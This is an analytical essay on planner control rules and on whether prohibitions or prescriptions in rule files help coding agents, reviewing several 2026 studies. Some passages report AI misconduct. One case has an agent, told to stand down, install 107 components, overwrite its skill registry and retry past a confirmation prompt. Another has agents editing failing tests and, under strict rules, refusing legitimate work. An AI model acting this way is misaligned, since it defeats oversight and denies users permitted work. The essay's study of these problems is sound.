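| Only one plane at a time flies to collect a waiting person | 5,075 | 434 |
| Planes refuel only when empty | 4,234 | 434 |

These changes cut the number of actions by 41% while keeping the knowledge as control rules. A comparison between TALplanner and SHOP2 would have had a different result if either team had stopped earlier.

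SHOP2's team had a further advantage in one domain, UM-Translog-2, because they had designed it themselves. It is a freight task with 38 kinds of action. The team found it fairly easy to describe as a task network but needed several months to translate it into the competition's standard language. TALplanner's team had to work out from that translation alone how packages may move, and concluded afterwards that they should probably have skipped the domain.

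Non-experts can write useful rules. Bacchus and Kabanza report that undergraduates at the University of Waterloo wrote effective ones in their first AI course. One student's car-pool planner produced 50-step plans in about a minute, using rules that pruned over 80% of the states the search generated.

### How rules and recipes mislead

The good-tower rule assumes that the table has room for every block. Suppose it has room for only three towers and already holds E alone, F alone, and D on C. The goal is to have D on the table, which a planner can achieve in four moves by stacking F on E and putting D in the free space. But the goal doesn't mention E or F, so both count as good towers and clause 1 forbids picking them up. If the hand picks up D instead, the rule leaves nowhere to put it, so the rule removes every solution.

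Bacchus and Kabanza therefore change the definition for tables with limited space, so that a block the goal doesn't mention counts as good only once every block that belongs on the table is there. Although the number of pallets in warehouses is also limited, Kvarnström and Magnusson could reuse a version of the original rule for stacks of crates, because the trucks can hold any number of crates while the planner rearranges the rest.

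Their own rules failed when the timing of actions changed. One rule required a plane that left a city to be at a useful destination one time step later, which worked when every action took one step. In the next version of ZenoTravel, a flight took 180 steps, so the rule banned all flights and TALplanner reported that every problem was unsolvable. The team fixed this by recording where each plane was heading and applying the rule to that destination.

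Other mistakes only made the plans worse. In the satellite domain, one rule allowed a satellite to turn only towards directions where it had something to do. The rule was based on the assumption that a direct turn was always quickest, but the competition's turning times were random. In one problem, a direct turn took 82.86 time units, while turning by way of two other directions took 1.18. The rule excluded many such detours, and the plans were considerably worse than those of some other planners.

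A faulty recipe can also make a planner accept a plan that misses the goal. TLPlan checks whether the final state meets the goal, so a bad control rule can prevent it from finding a plan but cannot make it accept a wrong one. SHOP2 checks whether it has completed the tasks. If the ZenoTravel recipe lacked its last step, the planner would fly every passenger to the right airport, leave them on the plane, and treat the task as complete. SHOP2's predecessor, SHOP, produced incorrect plans at the 2000 competition, and the judges disqualified it from two domains. Nau and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in descriptions the team wrote entirely by hand. They later wrote a program to translate the official actions, which gave them a correct starting point.

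Incomplete knowledge does less harm when it is written as prohibitions than as recipes. Nau explains that SHOP2 takes only the actions its methods, or recipes, provide for, while TLPlan and TALplanner try everything their rules don't prohibit. A missing recipe can therefore leave SHOP2 without a plan. TALplanner still solved one ZenoTravel problem before it had a rule about where planes could fly, though its plan took 123 actions over 60 time steps. With the rule, it needed 20 actions and 7 steps.

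### Macro-operators and the cost of advice

A macro-operator is a less restrictive kind of recipe. It combines several actions, such as taking a crate off a truck and dropping it on a stack, into a single action that the planner can use alongside the ordinary ones.

Macros shorten plans but add choices in each state. The ten-move task from earlier has about a million possible move sequences. Adding two macros of two actions each raises the number of choices per state from four to six. If the whole plan can be built from five macros, the planner has only 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences to search. If the macros are useless, it has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Banning a wrong action, by contrast, always reduces the number of sequences.

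Muppasani, Pallagani and colleagues (2023) found both effects in *A Planning Ontology to Represent and Exploit Planning Knowledge for Performance Efficiency*. They extracted frequent pairs of actions from stored plans, gave them to a standard planner as macros, and tested it on 20 problems in each domain.

| Domain | States expanded without macros | States expanded with macros |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 20,219 | 18 |
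| Gripper (a robot carries objects between rooms) | 2,672 | 510 |
| Driverlog (drivers and trucks deliver packages) | 3,753 | 14,888 |

In Driverlog, the planner expanded four times as many states with macros as without them. Muppasani and colleagues explain that the extra actions widened the search and made it harder for the planner to identify the best action from its estimates. These figures are counts of states, so they don't reflect any change in the time spent on each.

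*Macro-FF* (Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues, 2011) notes that the overhead of poor macros can outweigh their benefit. Researchers call this the utility problem, after work by Steven Minton in 1988. One of the paper's two methods therefore tries candidate macros on easy problems, counts how often each appears in the solutions and keeps only the best two.

Control rules can slow a planner down because it has to check them in every state. If checking a rule doubles the time per state, the rule has to eliminate more than half the states to be worth having. A rule that compares every combination of three blocks needs up to a million checks per state when there are 100 blocks. Bacchus and Kabanza found that such checks did not slow TLPlan much in their tests, but they had written the rules by hand and could leave out any that did not help. A program that learns rules has to select the useful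 ones itself.

### Prescribing subgoals

A sketch is a set of rules that prescribes the next subgoal and leaves the planner to find the actions that reach it. It resembles plan-based reward shaping in this way. For the blocks world, a sketch might prescribe "put one more block in its final position".

In the five-block example, the first subgoal is to get A onto B, which takes four moves, and the second is to get D onto A, which takes two. With four choices per state, the planner has to consider at most 4⁴ + 4² = 272 sequences of those lengths, compared with 4⁶ = 4,096 for the whole problem. However, a planner that commits to each subgoal may reach one from which it can no longer get to the final goal.

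Control rules can express subgoals too. For tables with limited space, Bacchus and Kabanza wrote a strategy that moves a block to its final position whenever it can. Otherwise the planner picks a block it will need next and uncovers it. Until that block is in place, the planner discards any plan with a move that neither brings the block closer to the top of its tower nor puts it in position. The strategy works by pruning, like the good-tower rule, but it prescribes most of what the planner does. Bacchus and Kabanza describe it as moving towards a program written for one domain.

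### Preferring instead of forbidding

Kvarnström and Magnusson trace some of their most complicated rules to the decision to express everything they knew as hard bans. For passengers who might change planes, they suggest that a better planner would prefer plans without changes but still allow the others. SHOP2 already has something similar within its recipes, which can sort the available planes by estimated cost so that the planner tries the lowest-cost plane first and can return to the others if that fails.

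Soft knowledge is also less risky in planning than in reinforcement learning. A planner that tries a bad alternative wastes only computing time, because it can discard the result before acting on it.

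## Whether "do not" rules or "do" rules make coding agents more successful

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits a project's files and runs commands to complete a software task. It gets its rules as ordinary text, whereas a planner enforces its control rules mechanically. Many developers keep these rules in a project file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

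A rule file adds text to the context, which is everything the model reads before it chooses its next action. Unlike a penalty in training, it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so its effect ends if someone deletes the file. Every written rule is also soft, meaning the model can break it, even if the rule contains the word "never".

### What developers put in rule files

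*Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) examines the rule files of 401 open-source projects that use Cursor, an AI code editor, and sorts their contents into five themes: project information, conventions, guidelines, instructions about the model's own behaviour, and examples. A typical rule names the library to use for styling web pages. Many rules repeat what a project's ordinary documentation would contain.

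Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, collected 679 rule files containing 25,532 rules. About 65% of the rules are specific to one project, such as where it stores a password. The rest cover general matters such as workflow and code style. Only 3% are in the safety category, which consists of prohibitions such as "do not modify unrelated files". The total share of prohibitions is probably higher, since some project-specific rules must be prohibitions too.

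Developers often make few changes to agent instruction files after writing them. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Islam, 2026) examined 3,387 files from 1,000 projects and found that 40% of the files in its maintenance analysis had only one recorded modification. The agent's experience doesn't update the file either, so a wrong rule can stay in force for a long time.

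### Random rules did as well as curated ones

Zhang and colleagues then tested rules in over 5,000 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in Python projects. The agent solves a task if its changes pass the project's tests. They ran every task three times and kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice, because rules are unlikely to change the result of a task that the agent always or never solves.

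| Rules in the file | Tasks solved | Tasks gained and lost, compared with no rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | |
| Written by the researchers | 63.8% | 14 gained, 6 lost |
| Random files from other projects | 63.8% | 12 gained, 4 lost |
| Popular files | 60.3% | 18 gained, 12 lost |
| Files from the wrong field of programming | 58.6% | 15 gained, 10 lost |
| Files from the right field | 56.9% | 11 gained, 7 lost |
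| Popular files with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% | 13 gained, 9 lost |
| CLAUDE.md files in their original format | 56.9% | 15 gained, 11 lost |

Random rules did as well as curated ones, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that having a rule file matters more than what is in it. Any instructions on roughly the right topic may make the model work more carefully, an effect they call context priming. Their evidence that rules help is that agents did better with each of the seven kinds of file than with no file. None of the seven improvements was statistically significant on its own, but all seven would occur by chance only 0.8% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

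But the comparisons are not independent, because all seven are against the same runs without rules. If those runs were unlucky, every kind of file would appear to help. Even if rules had no effect, the condition without rules would come last out of eight about one time in eight.

The later experiments suggest that the first baseline was low by chance. In the second experiment, which used the same number of tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules, slightly more than its average of 59.6% with the seven kinds of file. In the last experiment, which used 35 tasks, it solved between 68.6% and 74.3% without rules in five measurements, but only 65.7% with a set of 18 curated rules. It is therefore doubtful whether rules helped this agent at all. Even if the full gain of 13.8 points was real, it amounts to eight tasks, or 1.6% of the 500 in the benchmark.

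### Removing one rule at a time

The claim about rule polarity (whether a rule says "do" or "do not") comes from the last experiment. Zhang and colleagues removed the 18 curated rules one at a time and reran the agent on the 35 tasks. They counted a rule as helpful if removing it lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points, and as harmful if removing it raised the rate by more than 5 points. Three rules were helpful and four were harmful.

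| Rule | Effect on success rate | Tasks solved only with the rule | Tasks solved only without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | +20.0 points | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Do not install new dependencies | +8.6 | 6 | 3 | 0.51 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | +5.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | −8.6 | 3 | 6 | 0.51 |
| Handle edge cases | −11.4 | 2 | 6 | 0.29 |
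| Read existing test files | −14.3 | 3 | 8 | 0.23 |
| Follow the existing code style | −14.3 | 2 | 7 | 0.18 |

Refactoring code means reorganising it without changing what it does. A dependency is an outside package that the code needs. The two columns of task counts follow from the reported effects and p-values. Each p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each task whose result changed were equally likely to get better or worse. For the first rule, it is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016.

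All three helpful rules are prohibitions, and all four harmful ones are prescriptions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a capable agent benefits from being told what to avoid but doesn't need a developer to explain how to code. They advise developers to prefer "do not" rules and to check "do" rules for unintended effects.

### Rules as shaped rewards

Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern through potential-based shaping, which guides an agent with extra rewards without changing the best policy. They compare rules that depend on the agent's situation, such as "if tests fail, fix the root cause", to these safe rewards, and rules that apply everywhere, such as "write clear code", to rewards that can distort the agent's behaviour. They count prohibitions among the safe rules because a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to break it.

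The analogy led to three predictions:

- Rules that depend on the situation should help more. Ten rules about tools and workflow gave a success rate of 63.8%, and ten about software architecture gave 53.4%. The order is as predicted, but the difference is not statistically significant.
- The harm from rules that apply everywhere should build up as a file gets longer. It did not. With anything from 0 to 50 rules, the agent solved between 59% and 67% of tasks, with no downward trend.
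- The effects of two rules should add up. This was roughly true for three of the five pairs tested. In one of the others, the agent solved 71.4% of tasks without rules, 54.3% with rule A and 65.7% with rule B. Adding the two losses predicts 48.6% for both rules together, but the agent solved 71.4%.

The researchers accept that the second prediction failed and the third held only in part, and they call the analogy a metaphor. It is loose even where it fits. The bonus that led the agent to ride the bicycle in circles also depended on the agent's situation. Potential-based shaping is safe because it takes back the bonus when the agent undoes its progress, and a written rule has no equivalent mechanism.

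The first experiment on rule types also doesn't support a preference for prohibitions. Agents succeeded on two more of the 58 tasks with rules about tools and workflow, which are mostly positive, than with safety rules (60.3%), which are mostly negative. That difference is too small to be evidence for "do" rules either.

### How strong the polarity result is

Each of the 35 tasks is worth 2.9 points, so a rule passes the 5-point threshold if the net change is two tasks. The agent ran only once per task with each set of rules, and chance can easily produce a change of that size. When the researchers removed the rule about dependencies, nine tasks changed result, six in one direction and three in the other. Nine coin flips give a split at least that uneven 51% of the time.

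Only the rule against unrelated refactoring has a statistically significant effect by itself. But the researchers tested 18 rules, so the chance that at least one would do this well by luck could be as high as 28%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore rest their case on the pattern across rules. If three "helpful" labels and four "harmful" ones fell at random on the seven rules in the table, the labels would match the wording perfectly one time in 35 (p = 0.029). This calculation leaves out the eleven rules that made little difference, and two of those are prohibitions. Counting all 18 rules, five are prohibitions and thirteen are prescriptions, and the two halves of the claim can be tested separately:

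- The probability that three helpful rules all happen to be among the five prohibitions is 10/816, or 0.012.
- The probability that four harmful rules all happen to be among the thirteen prescriptions is 715/3,060, or 0.23.

The link between "do not" rules and helping is fairly strong, but the link between "do" rules and hurting is weak because most of the rules were prescriptions. Even the stronger link depends on counting two rules as helpful when their effects could easily be due to chance. If only the refactoring rule counts as helpful, the probability that it would be a prohibition by chance is 5/18, or 0.28. A test that uses the size of every effect instead of a threshold gives a p-value of about 0.13.

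Another experiment in the same study shows that results for single rules are unstable. The researchers took 17 tasks that the agent solved reliably without rules and added each rule by itself. "Do not install new dependencies", the second most helpful rule in the first test, was now among the three worst, with four failures. But the agent also failed two of the 17 tasks when it tried them again without rules. At that failure rate, two or three of the 18 rules should show four or more failures by chance, so the four failures are not good evidence that the rule does harm.

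The rules also differ in content, not just wording. The three helpful prohibitions all limit how much the agent changes. SWE-bench rewards small fixes that pass the tests, so unrelated changes can only do harm there. The study's list includes a positive version of the same advice, "make minimal, targeted changes". Without it, the agent solved only one fewer task, but the prohibitions on unrelated changes were still in the file. "Preserve backward compatibility" could equally be worded "do not break backward compatibility", which would put a prohibition among the harmful rules. Separating polarity from content would require wording each rule both ways and comparing the results, which the study did not do.

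### Other controlled tests of rule files

Two other studies from 2026 compared agents with and without rule files and found little effect on success. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Files written by language models lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Files written by the projects' developers, available only for the second set, raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second.

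The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. With a rule file, they ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. This supports part of what Zhang and colleagues say about "do" rules, that they add work, but the extra work did not clearly make the agents fail more often. Removing particular categories of instruction from the generated files did not change the results.

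The uv result also bears on which rules will stay useful as models improve. Zhang and colleagues expect prohibitions to last longer than advice on how to code, because prohibitions express priorities a model cannot learn in training, while the advice becomes redundant. But a project's choice of package manager is just as hard for a model to guess, and it is most naturally stated as a "do" rule. Whether a rule stays useful probably depends on whether the model could have known the information without the file.

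Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a rule file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. To find out why the files made so little difference, Khatri examined attempts that narrowly failed. In one, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In these attempts, the agents lacked skill at implementing the change, not facts about the project that a rule file could have supplied.

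One fact did seem to change how Claude Code worked. In a project whose rule file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes, the agent ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the file and 3.7 times without it. It also finished about 23% sooner with the file. With only a handful of tasks, this could still be chance. The warning gives the tests' running time and leaves the agent to decide what to do about it, so it is neither a "do" nor a "do not" rule.

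A single "do" rule can still sharply lower an agent's score. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same 278-word file and scored their work with hidden tests. Under one rule, any operation that a client might retry, such as a payment, had to require a unique key so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. Codex applied this rule to operations that did not need a key under the task's instructions. Its average score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

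Codex's reading was defensible, because another line in the file recommended the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex did the extra work despite the file's prohibition "do not invent scope". Each agent attempted each task once, so it is unclear how often Codex would make the same choice.

### Prohibitions on unrequested work

A ban on unrequested work helps only if the agent would otherwise do such work. Forbidding unrelated changes supplies log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.5 bits of information, if the agent would make them in 30% of its runs, but only about 0.01 bits if it would make them in 1%. The same reasoning applies to prescriptions. Removing "run the existing test suite" made no difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the agent ran the tests anyway.

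Developers can find out what an agent tends to do wrong by studying its failed runs. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 records of misbehaviour by coding agents into 15 conditional rules. Each rule has fields for when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions and what to do instead. Under one rule, an agent faced with a failing test must not change the test unless the task is to correct it, and must fix the code instead.

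They tested the rules on 100 new tasks, with three runs per task, using Claude Code and the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task completed correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Some form of misbehaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |

The gain in full success is statistically significant, but the fall in completed legitimate work is not. However, the agent became much more likely to refuse work it should have done, the usual risk of an overly broad prohibition. Every task also contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, so the test favours rules about what to avoid. Each rule combines a prohibition with a prescribed alternative action, and the experiment does not test either alone.

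### Lessons from failures and successes

Some agents write their own rules by storing lessons from past tasks and reading them before new tasks. Researchers can compare lessons from failed attempts with lessons from successful ones. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared the two over 720 tasks per condition, using an agent that had to find and use the right tools for each request. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) compared them using an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household.

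| Lessons in memory | Finding and using tools | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 61.2% |
| From failures only | 71.0% | 83.8% |
| From successes only | 72.2% | 86.8% |
| From both | 73.2% | 96.3% |

In both studies, lessons from successes did slightly better than lessons from failures, and the combination did best, but the differences were not statistically significant in the tool-use study. *MAGE* (2026) also found a benefit from adding successes to failures. Its agent scored 88.2% on a set of school mathematics problems with both and 80.4% with failures alone, although the results with failures alone varied widely.

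With lessons from failures, the tool-using agent found 81.0% of the tools it needed, compared with 78.7% with lessons from successes. But it took more turns to finish (6.3 against 5.4), and a smaller share of its tool calls were correct (49.0% against 56.2%). Many of the lessons from failures were more like a checklist for splitting a request into parts and continuing to work on any that remained. If they had simply been prohibitions, one would expect the opposite results.

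A failed attempt can teach an agent what to do, such as "search for each tool separately", and a successful one can produce a prohibition, such as "do not use one search for everything". The tool-use study acknowledges that it did not separate where a lesson came from and what it advised, so its results provide little evidence about whether "do" or "do not" rules work better.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, found the opposite order. In a Minecraft crafting task and a set of simulated science experiments, agents did better with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and best with both. But of the three kinds of memory, lessons from failures alone also led agents to fail most often on tasks they could usually solve without a memory. They failed 9.3% of these crafting tasks and 9.4% of these science tasks.

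The reason is that a failed run seldom shows which of its many actions caused the failure. In the crafting task, one lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that worked, and an agent that trusted the lesson failed. Recipes can mislead an agent too. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports that a robot reused stored coordinates in 41 of its 93 failures, often in the same way as when it succeeded.

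Lee and colleagues reduced the damage by linking every lesson to a record of the run it came from. In the crafting example, an agent with these links checked the wrong lesson against the record of a successful run, discarded the lesson and completed the task. With the same lessons from failures, the links lowered the failure rate on previously solvable tasks from 9.3% to 7.1% in crafting and from 9.4% to 8.9% in the science experiments.

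## Whether language models obey prohibitions as reliably as instructions

A written rule improves an agent's work only if the agent follows it and following it helps. Codex, for example, followed the rule about unique keys, but its score fell by a third.

Tests that count solved tasks mix the two questions. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability v₀ if nobody states it and v₁ if somebody does, and each violation costs c. Stating the rule then gains

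(v₀ − v₁) × c.

A ban that lowers the violation rate from 80% to 44% prevents 36 violations per 100 attempts, while one that lowers it from 2% to 1% prevents only one, even though the agent obeys the second ban 99% of the time. Experiments on obedience measure the violation rate with the ban (v₁), but only some also measure the rate without it (v₀).

### Naming the forbidden word

One proposed reason that language models disobey prohibitions is that a prohibition has to name what it forbids. People who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Language models might have a similar problem, since including a word in the prompt can make a model more likely to output it.

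Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how reliably Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model whose internal activity researchers can inspect, obeys an instruction not to use a particular word. Rana used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as one asking for the capital of France. The model answered each prompt 16 times under an instruction not to use that word. Rana also calculated how likely the model was to use the word without the instruction.

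| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 5% |
| 20% to 40% | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 21% |
| 60% to 80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The more the model favoured a word, the more often it broke the ban. Even in the last row, the ban roughly halved the word's use.

To find out why bans fail, Rana looked at the model's single preferred answer to each prompt, which contained the forbidden word in 624 cases. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27.2% of these failures, as the priming theory predicts, but it had also done so in 12.8% of the successes. In another 40% of the failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, but not by enough to keep the word out. In the rest, it made little difference.

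These figures imply that the model failed on 41% of the prompts where the ban raised the word's probability and on 22% of the others. So priming is a limited risk factor. Even if better wording prevented every failure in the first group, the overall failure rate would fall only from 25% to 18%.

The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern does little to explain the failures. Failures and successes differed mainly in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In failures, the feed-forward networks in those layers, which process each position separately, pushed harder towards the forbidden word, and attention pushed against it less.

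The test also makes prohibitions unusually hard to obey. The forbidden word is the only good one-word answer, so a model that obeys has to give a bad answer.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models for rebound. Each of their 5,000 prompts named a topic, told the model not to mention a word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text. In most models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest of these texts. Rebound was strongest when the added text was about the same topic. Typically, 15 to 20 attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on, accounted for at least 80% of the effect.

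This comparison doesn't separate the effect of banning a word from the effect of mentioning it, since any mention might make the word more likely soon afterward. The researchers also used prompts without the ban, but those prompts didn't mention the word either. A better control would mention the word without forbidding it. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models tested, showed little or no rebound.

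### What happens inside a model when it reads "not"

Newer models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", counting only cases where the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. The models repeated the same answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of these cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%.

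The researchers traced the process in Gemma 3 12B, an open model:

1. In the early layers, "not" changes how the model processes "the capital of", the words that determine what kind of answer to give.
2. By the middle layers, this change reaches the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. It is similar for all questions, whatever their answers.
3. Some attention heads then draw less on "Spain", which weakens the recall of "Madrid". Others draw more on "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
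4. Certain neurons promote a favourite alternative, such as "Paris".

When the researchers removed the shared change from the second step, the model returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases.

The model weakens the right answer and promotes a favoured one, rather than using the right answer to work out what to exclude. It can therefore fail if it weakens the right answer too little or if the favoured answer is the one it should avoid. In one attention head, the weight on words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it didn't. Models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, which matches Rana's finding about likely words.

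This result reveals a weakness in handling "not", but it doesn't measure how often an agent will ignore a rule such as "do not edit this file". The test used negated questions rather than rules, and many people would take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error.

### Rules that go against a model's habits

In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each. Two of the six rules required the model to avoid its usual approach. Models obeyed those rules 90.5% of the time and the others 99.8%. Shortening the rules to tags made no measurable difference.

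Tang suggests that models follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y", because a ban requires the model to suppress an approach it already tends to use. The study did not test this by wording the same rule both ways.

Two rules about styling web pages caused 36 of the 47 failures. One required a technique called CSS Modules, and the other banned inline styles, which models tend to use instead. Models broke the first in 81% of runs and the second in 90%, so a "do" rule and a "do not" rule against the same habit both failed most of the time. The rules came from different tasks, though, and the first task also required all the code to be in one file, which is incompatible with CSS Modules. Models obeyed the other rules against their habits about 98% of the time.

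*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing prohibitions with instructions. The study tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks and judged each relevant rule separately. It doesn't give a compliance rate for prohibitions alone, but it groups prohibitions with maximum limits and requirements with minimum limits. The last two rows of the table are derived from the models' average scores.

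| Kind of rule | Judgements | Share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 8,443 | 20.8% |
| Requires an action or sets a minimum | 27,306 | 23.8% |
| Goes against the models' habits | 19,449 | about 28% |
| Does not go against their habits | 18,167 | about 16% |

The models broke slightly fewer prohibitions and upper limits than requirements and lower limits. All 12 models did worse on rules that went against their usual behavior, and this difference was about four times as large.

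A three-point difference is too small to rank the two forms. The rules differ in content, and a language model helped to make 87% of the judgements. When the researchers tried a different model as judge, the two judges agreed on only 62% of a sample. An agent can also easily obey a prohibition by accident, by never thinking of the banned action. To identify the models' habits, the researchers ran tasks without the rule, which is a way of measuring v₀. But they could trace fewer than half of the judgements on rules against habits to labels from those runs.

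Average compliance over a whole task could also hide a difference that develops over time. There is some evidence that in long sessions, compliance with prohibitions declines sooner than compliance with instructions.

A clear rule can overcome a strong pattern. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents worked on projects whose existing code all followed one pattern, but the developer wanted another. Without guidance, no agent in 60 trials produced working code in the new pattern. With an example of the new pattern, 38 did, and with a written rule that described it and gave it priority over the existing code, 59 did. The existing pattern came from the project's files, though, and a habit from training may be harder to change.

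### Why "do not" rules can still help

All three helpful rules in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were prohibitions. This is possible even if models have trouble with negation, partly because the experiment counted solved tasks rather than broken rules. A prohibition that an agent sometimes breaks can still help it solve more tasks, as long as the agent would do the prohibited thing more often without the rule.

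Claude Opus 4.6, the model Zhang and colleagues used, is also far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model in Rana's test or the open models in the rebound experiments.

I think the most important difference between the bans is what they rule out. "Do not refactor unrelated code" rules out optional work, so the agent can obey by doing less and still finish the task. A ban on "Paris" rules out the only good answer, and a ban on inline styles forces the model to find another way to style the page.

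If the refactoring ban really saved seven of the 35 tasks, then without it the agent would have refactored unrelated code in at least those seven. That is still a much weaker tendency than an 80% chance of saying "Paris". This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has yet compared bans on extras with bans on a model's main approach, and the evidence that prohibitions helped was weak.

### A general instruction against a specific ban

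An agent may also have to weigh a prohibition against other instructions. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case from a university lab. The lab's main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a developer tool. The lead researcher decided against it, and another agent sent a message to "stand down", which the main agent acknowledged.

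Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. After the agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem, the researcher said "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent took this as approval. It installed 107 components, overwrote the registry of its 17 existing skills and tried to run a command with administrator rights. The researcher stopped it after about twelve minutes.

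The agent's guidelines included "be resourceful before asking" but also an instruction to ask first about anything uncertain. Cuadros and Maiga think the general instruction to be resourceful outweighed the specific one not to install the tool, once the thread had made the tool seem relevant again. A single case cannot establish this. The ambiguous "continué" may be enough to explain what happened, and the agent itself gave its misreading of that word as the cause.

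The case shows how little protection a message gives without enforcement. The guidelines did not mention software installation, so only the agents' messages banned it. When the first attempt to install stopped at a confirmation prompt, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the prompt. The computer's permission system blocked the administrator command, which no message had specifically forbidden.

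A rule's location can affect whether a model follows it over a conflicting rule. In a separate experiment with nine models, Huang and colleagues put contradictory style rules in different parts of an agent's instructions. The models followed rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message about equally often when these conflicted, and tended to follow them over rules in descriptions of tools or skills. The experiment did not include messages between agents.

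### Alternatives and training

A developer can make a ban easier to follow by adding what to do instead, as Dai and Wang do in their rules.

Another experiment by Tang suggests that the alternative has to cover everything the model needs the banned tool for. Claude Opus received eight bans on common programming tools, each with a replacement, such as os.path in place of pathlib. It obeyed seven of the bans in all nine runs and broke the eighth in all nine. The eighth ban was on urllib, a library for working with web addresses, and the replacement was raw network sockets. The model sent its requests through sockets but still used urllib to split addresses into their parts, which sockets cannot do. Tang did not test the same bans without replacements, so it is unclear how much the replacements helped.

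Rana proposes leaving the forbidden word out of the prohibition, for example by writing "do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris". This might prevent failures caused by priming, but Rana did not test it and does not expect it to help when the model is already too likely to produce the word.

Yoon and colleagues trained a model to respond more strongly to "not". Their method takes the scores (logits) that the model gives to possible answers and exaggerates the change that "not" already causes:

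target = score without "not" + β × (score with "not" − score without "not").

With β = 1, the target is the model's existing scores. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 7 without "not", and 8 and 7.5 with it. If the designer wants "Paris" to lead by half of the original 3-point margin for "Madrid", β has to be 1.8, which gives "Madrid" 6.4 and "Paris" 7.9. If "Madrid" had started at 12 and "not" had shifted the scores by the same amounts, β would have to be 3. The method therefore trains the model hardest where it was most confident, which is also where it failed most often.

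After this training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 97% of the time on new questions from the same source, up from 58%. On five other sets of questions, the rate rose from 47% to 85%. The model's general abilities barely changed. A common method that trains on preferred and rejected answers achieved an even higher rate, but only about half of its new answers were of the right kind. The researchers did not test whether their training makes agents better at obeying rules.

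### Turning written rules into checks

A developer can also enforce a rule in software outside the model. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports that vendors' guides describe prompt files as advice and, for strict rules, recommend hooks, which are programs that run automatically during a session. Like an action mask, a hook can block an action however likely the model is to choose it. In Dhuri's test, a filter between the agents and a simulated service blocked all 11 forbidden requests made in the runs that used it.

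Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a system that converts a rule file into checks of this kind:

1. The program reads the file together with its headings. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a complete rule about backend tests.
2. A language model sorts the rules into four groups: rules about commands, rules about code, rules about how parts of a project may depend on one another, and design principles that require judgement.
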